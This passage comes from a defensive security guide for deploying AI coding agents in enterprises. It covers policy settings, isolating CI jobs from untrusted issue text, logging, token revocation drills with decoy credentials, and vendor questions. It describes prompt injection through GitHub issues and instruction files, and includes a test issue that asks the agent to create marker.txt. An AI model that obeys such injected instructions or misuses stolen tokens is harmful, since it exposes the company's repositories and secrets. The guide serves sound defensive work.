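- Another policy replaced it. Claude Code by default takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the rest without a warning, Anthropic explains. An administrator who adds one small setting in Anthropic's web console could therefore switch off most of a stricter policy already installed on the company's laptops.
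- The agent runs somewhere else. Policies installed on a laptop don't reach sessions in Anthropic's cloud.

The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes Claude Code exit if it can't download the policy. The company has to install this setting on the machine itself for it to cover the first launch. While Anthropic's server is unreachable, nobody can start Claude Code. For Codex, administrators can keep a copy of the requirements in a system file on each machine. The company can test either setup by blocking the policy download on a new machine and starting the agent. Claude Code's `/status` command also shows which sources are in use and which it skipped.

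An enterprise deployment needs at least Claude Code 2.1.196, Codex CLI 0.146.0, Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and mcp-remote 0.1.16 to include the fixes from the earlier cases. Its policy may require a later version of Claude Code, because some protections are missing from 2.1.196. For example, Claude Code needs 2.1.273 or later to enforce a lock on MCP servers regardless of which administrator's source contains it. Anthropic's `requiredMinimumVersion` setting stops an outdated program from starting but doesn't end open sessions, so someone also has to ask developers to restart.

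### Split up the CI jobs that outsiders can reach

Start with a search for the events that strangers can cause:

```
grep -rlE "issues|issue_comment|pull_request_target" .github/workflows
```

This produces a list of files for a person to read, including some false matches. It misses scheduled jobs that read issues overnight, so an enterprise should also search for every workflow that runs an agent and find out whose text reaches it. Each of these workflows needs three separations.

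An enterprise deployment should separate reading from writing. The job that reads untrusted text should have no write permission and no secrets beyond what the model needs. A second job, which doesn't use a model, can carry out a small set of permitted actions, as in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. OWASP recommends requiring that a person approve before an agent in CI can push commits or change workflows.

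Releases also need to be separate from caches, so a job that holds publishing credentials should download its packages again each time.

Each agent run needs its own folder, with reviewed copies of `AGENTS.md` and similar instruction files. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to these files as carefully as changes to the build system. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file can name the people who must approve those changes. OWASP also advises treating output passed from one agent to another as untrusted.

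A team can test all three in a private copy of the repository with dummy secrets. An account without special rights opens an issue that asks the agent to create a file called `marker.txt`, and the team then looks for that file in later jobs and in the finished release. A refusal shows only that one wording failed. A better test replaces the agent with a short script that creates the marker wherever the agent could write. This shows what could happen if the model followed every injected instruction, and the result doesn't change when the vendor updates the model.

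### Keep logs from GitHub and from the agent

An investigator needs the agent's log as well as GitHub's audit log. The audit log can show that an account cloned 60 repositories, but not that the agent did so after reading a strange issue.

| Source | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Clones, pushes, new apps, tokens and keys, changes to workflows | What a stolen token did |
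| Agent | Requests, approvals, tool calls and their results, use of MCP servers | Why the agent acted |
| Network or credential proxy | Allowed and blocked requests | Where data may have gone |
| Developer's computer | Programs that the agent started | Commands that never reached the model |

Records of clones and pushes can disappear from GitHub's audit log within days, so a company should copy them to its own storage. Codex can export agent events in a standard log format. OpenAI (2026) uses these logs internally. When a security tool reports unusual activity by Codex, an AI system compares the alert with the developer's request and the agent's actions, then sends its analysis to the security team.

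In OpenAI's example of its own settings, logging of developers' prompts is turned on, but the company advises administrators to leave it off unless company policy allows it. Prompts help explain an incident, but they can contain personal information or a pasted password. A reasonable compromise is to keep them for a short time and let only the incident team read them.

The government guidance says that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. It also describes how a thief acting under a trusted agent's identity leaves records that look legitimate. Matching pushes to agent sessions across the two logs helps, because a push in the agent's name with no matching session is suspicious. Anthropic makes this easier by adding a session link to every commit that Claude creates in Anthropic's cloud, and administrators should leave this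 feature on.

Datadog Security Labs suggests watching laptops for an agent that starts Git, Python or a shell from inside the project folder, especially before the developer's first request. Legitimate tools do this too, so the alert needs other evidence, such as an unfamiliar project or an unexpected connection.

### Revoke everything, then rehearse it

After a theft, the team should first stop whatever issues GitHub tokens, because a thief who still has a Codex login may be able to get a new one.

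| Step | What to end | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent logins | End all of the person's sessions with the AI company |
| 2 | CI jobs | Cancel running jobs and disable the workflow |
| 3 | Installation tokens | Suspend or uninstall the app, or wait up to an hour |
| 4 | User and personal access tokens | Revoke the app's authorisation; delete personal tokens |
| 5 | API keys, cloud access and publishing tokens | Delete them at each service |
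| 6 | Anything the thief left behind | Look for new keys, apps, workflows and releases |

In the last step, the team should clear stored containers. OpenAI provides a button that clears the ones Codex has saved for an environment. The team should then test any old credentials it has copies of, because Cline's staff believed they had revoked a token that still worked.

Revoking all tokens interrupts developers and may stop releases, so teams hesitate to do it on weak evidence. A rehearsal shows how long the interruption lasts and who has the authority to order the revocation.

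A decoy credential, which is a real token with almost no access and no legitimate use, makes the rehearsal safe. The team can create a separate GitHub account that can read one empty private repository, make a token limited to that repository, and put it in a test container where an agent's token might be. A colleague then uses the token from an unfamiliar computer to list the repository's branches. The team measures the time until someone notices and the time until GitHub refuses the token.

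Suppose a simulated token theft takes 30 minutes to trigger an alert, and revoking the token takes another 90. A thief with a real token for 400 repositories would have had access to them for two hours. If nobody notices the simulation, the company has found a gap in its logs without a real theft.

The team can issue a new decoy and leave it in place after the drill. Any later use is worth investigating, even if it turns out that an agent found the token and tried it. A decoy catches only a thief who uses it, so the lack of an alert doesn't show that the real tokens are safe.

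### Questions for vendors

A customer can't run most of these tests on a vendor's servers, so the vendor should explain in writing what happens there for the customer's particular product and plan.

- Does the GitHub token enter the container? If so, at which stage, in which file or variable, and when does it leave?
- Does each token cover one repository or the whole installation, and can the customer narrow it?
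- Which traffic bypasses the network rules? In Anthropic's cloud, for example, connections to MCP services go through Anthropic's servers and not through the customer's allowlist.
- What happens if the sandbox can't start or the central policy can't load?
- Which files in a project can start a program, both before and after the user trusts the folder?
- How quickly can an administrator end every session for one person, and do tokens already issued stop working too?
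- If the vendor fixes a flaw in its own servers that gets no CVE number, will it tell the affected customers and search its logs for earlier use?
- Which behaviours does the vendor exclude from its definition of a vulnerability?

A company has to cover the risks its vendor treats as out of scope. Anthropic, for instance, declined a report about MCP servers that start once a user trusts a folder, and it says its security-review action isn't hardened against prompt injection. Such limits can be reasonable, but a behaviour the vendor excludes may never get a patch, a CVE number or an alert from a scanner. The customer should ask for a list of exclusions, with the setting that turns off each behaviour, and ask again after every major release.
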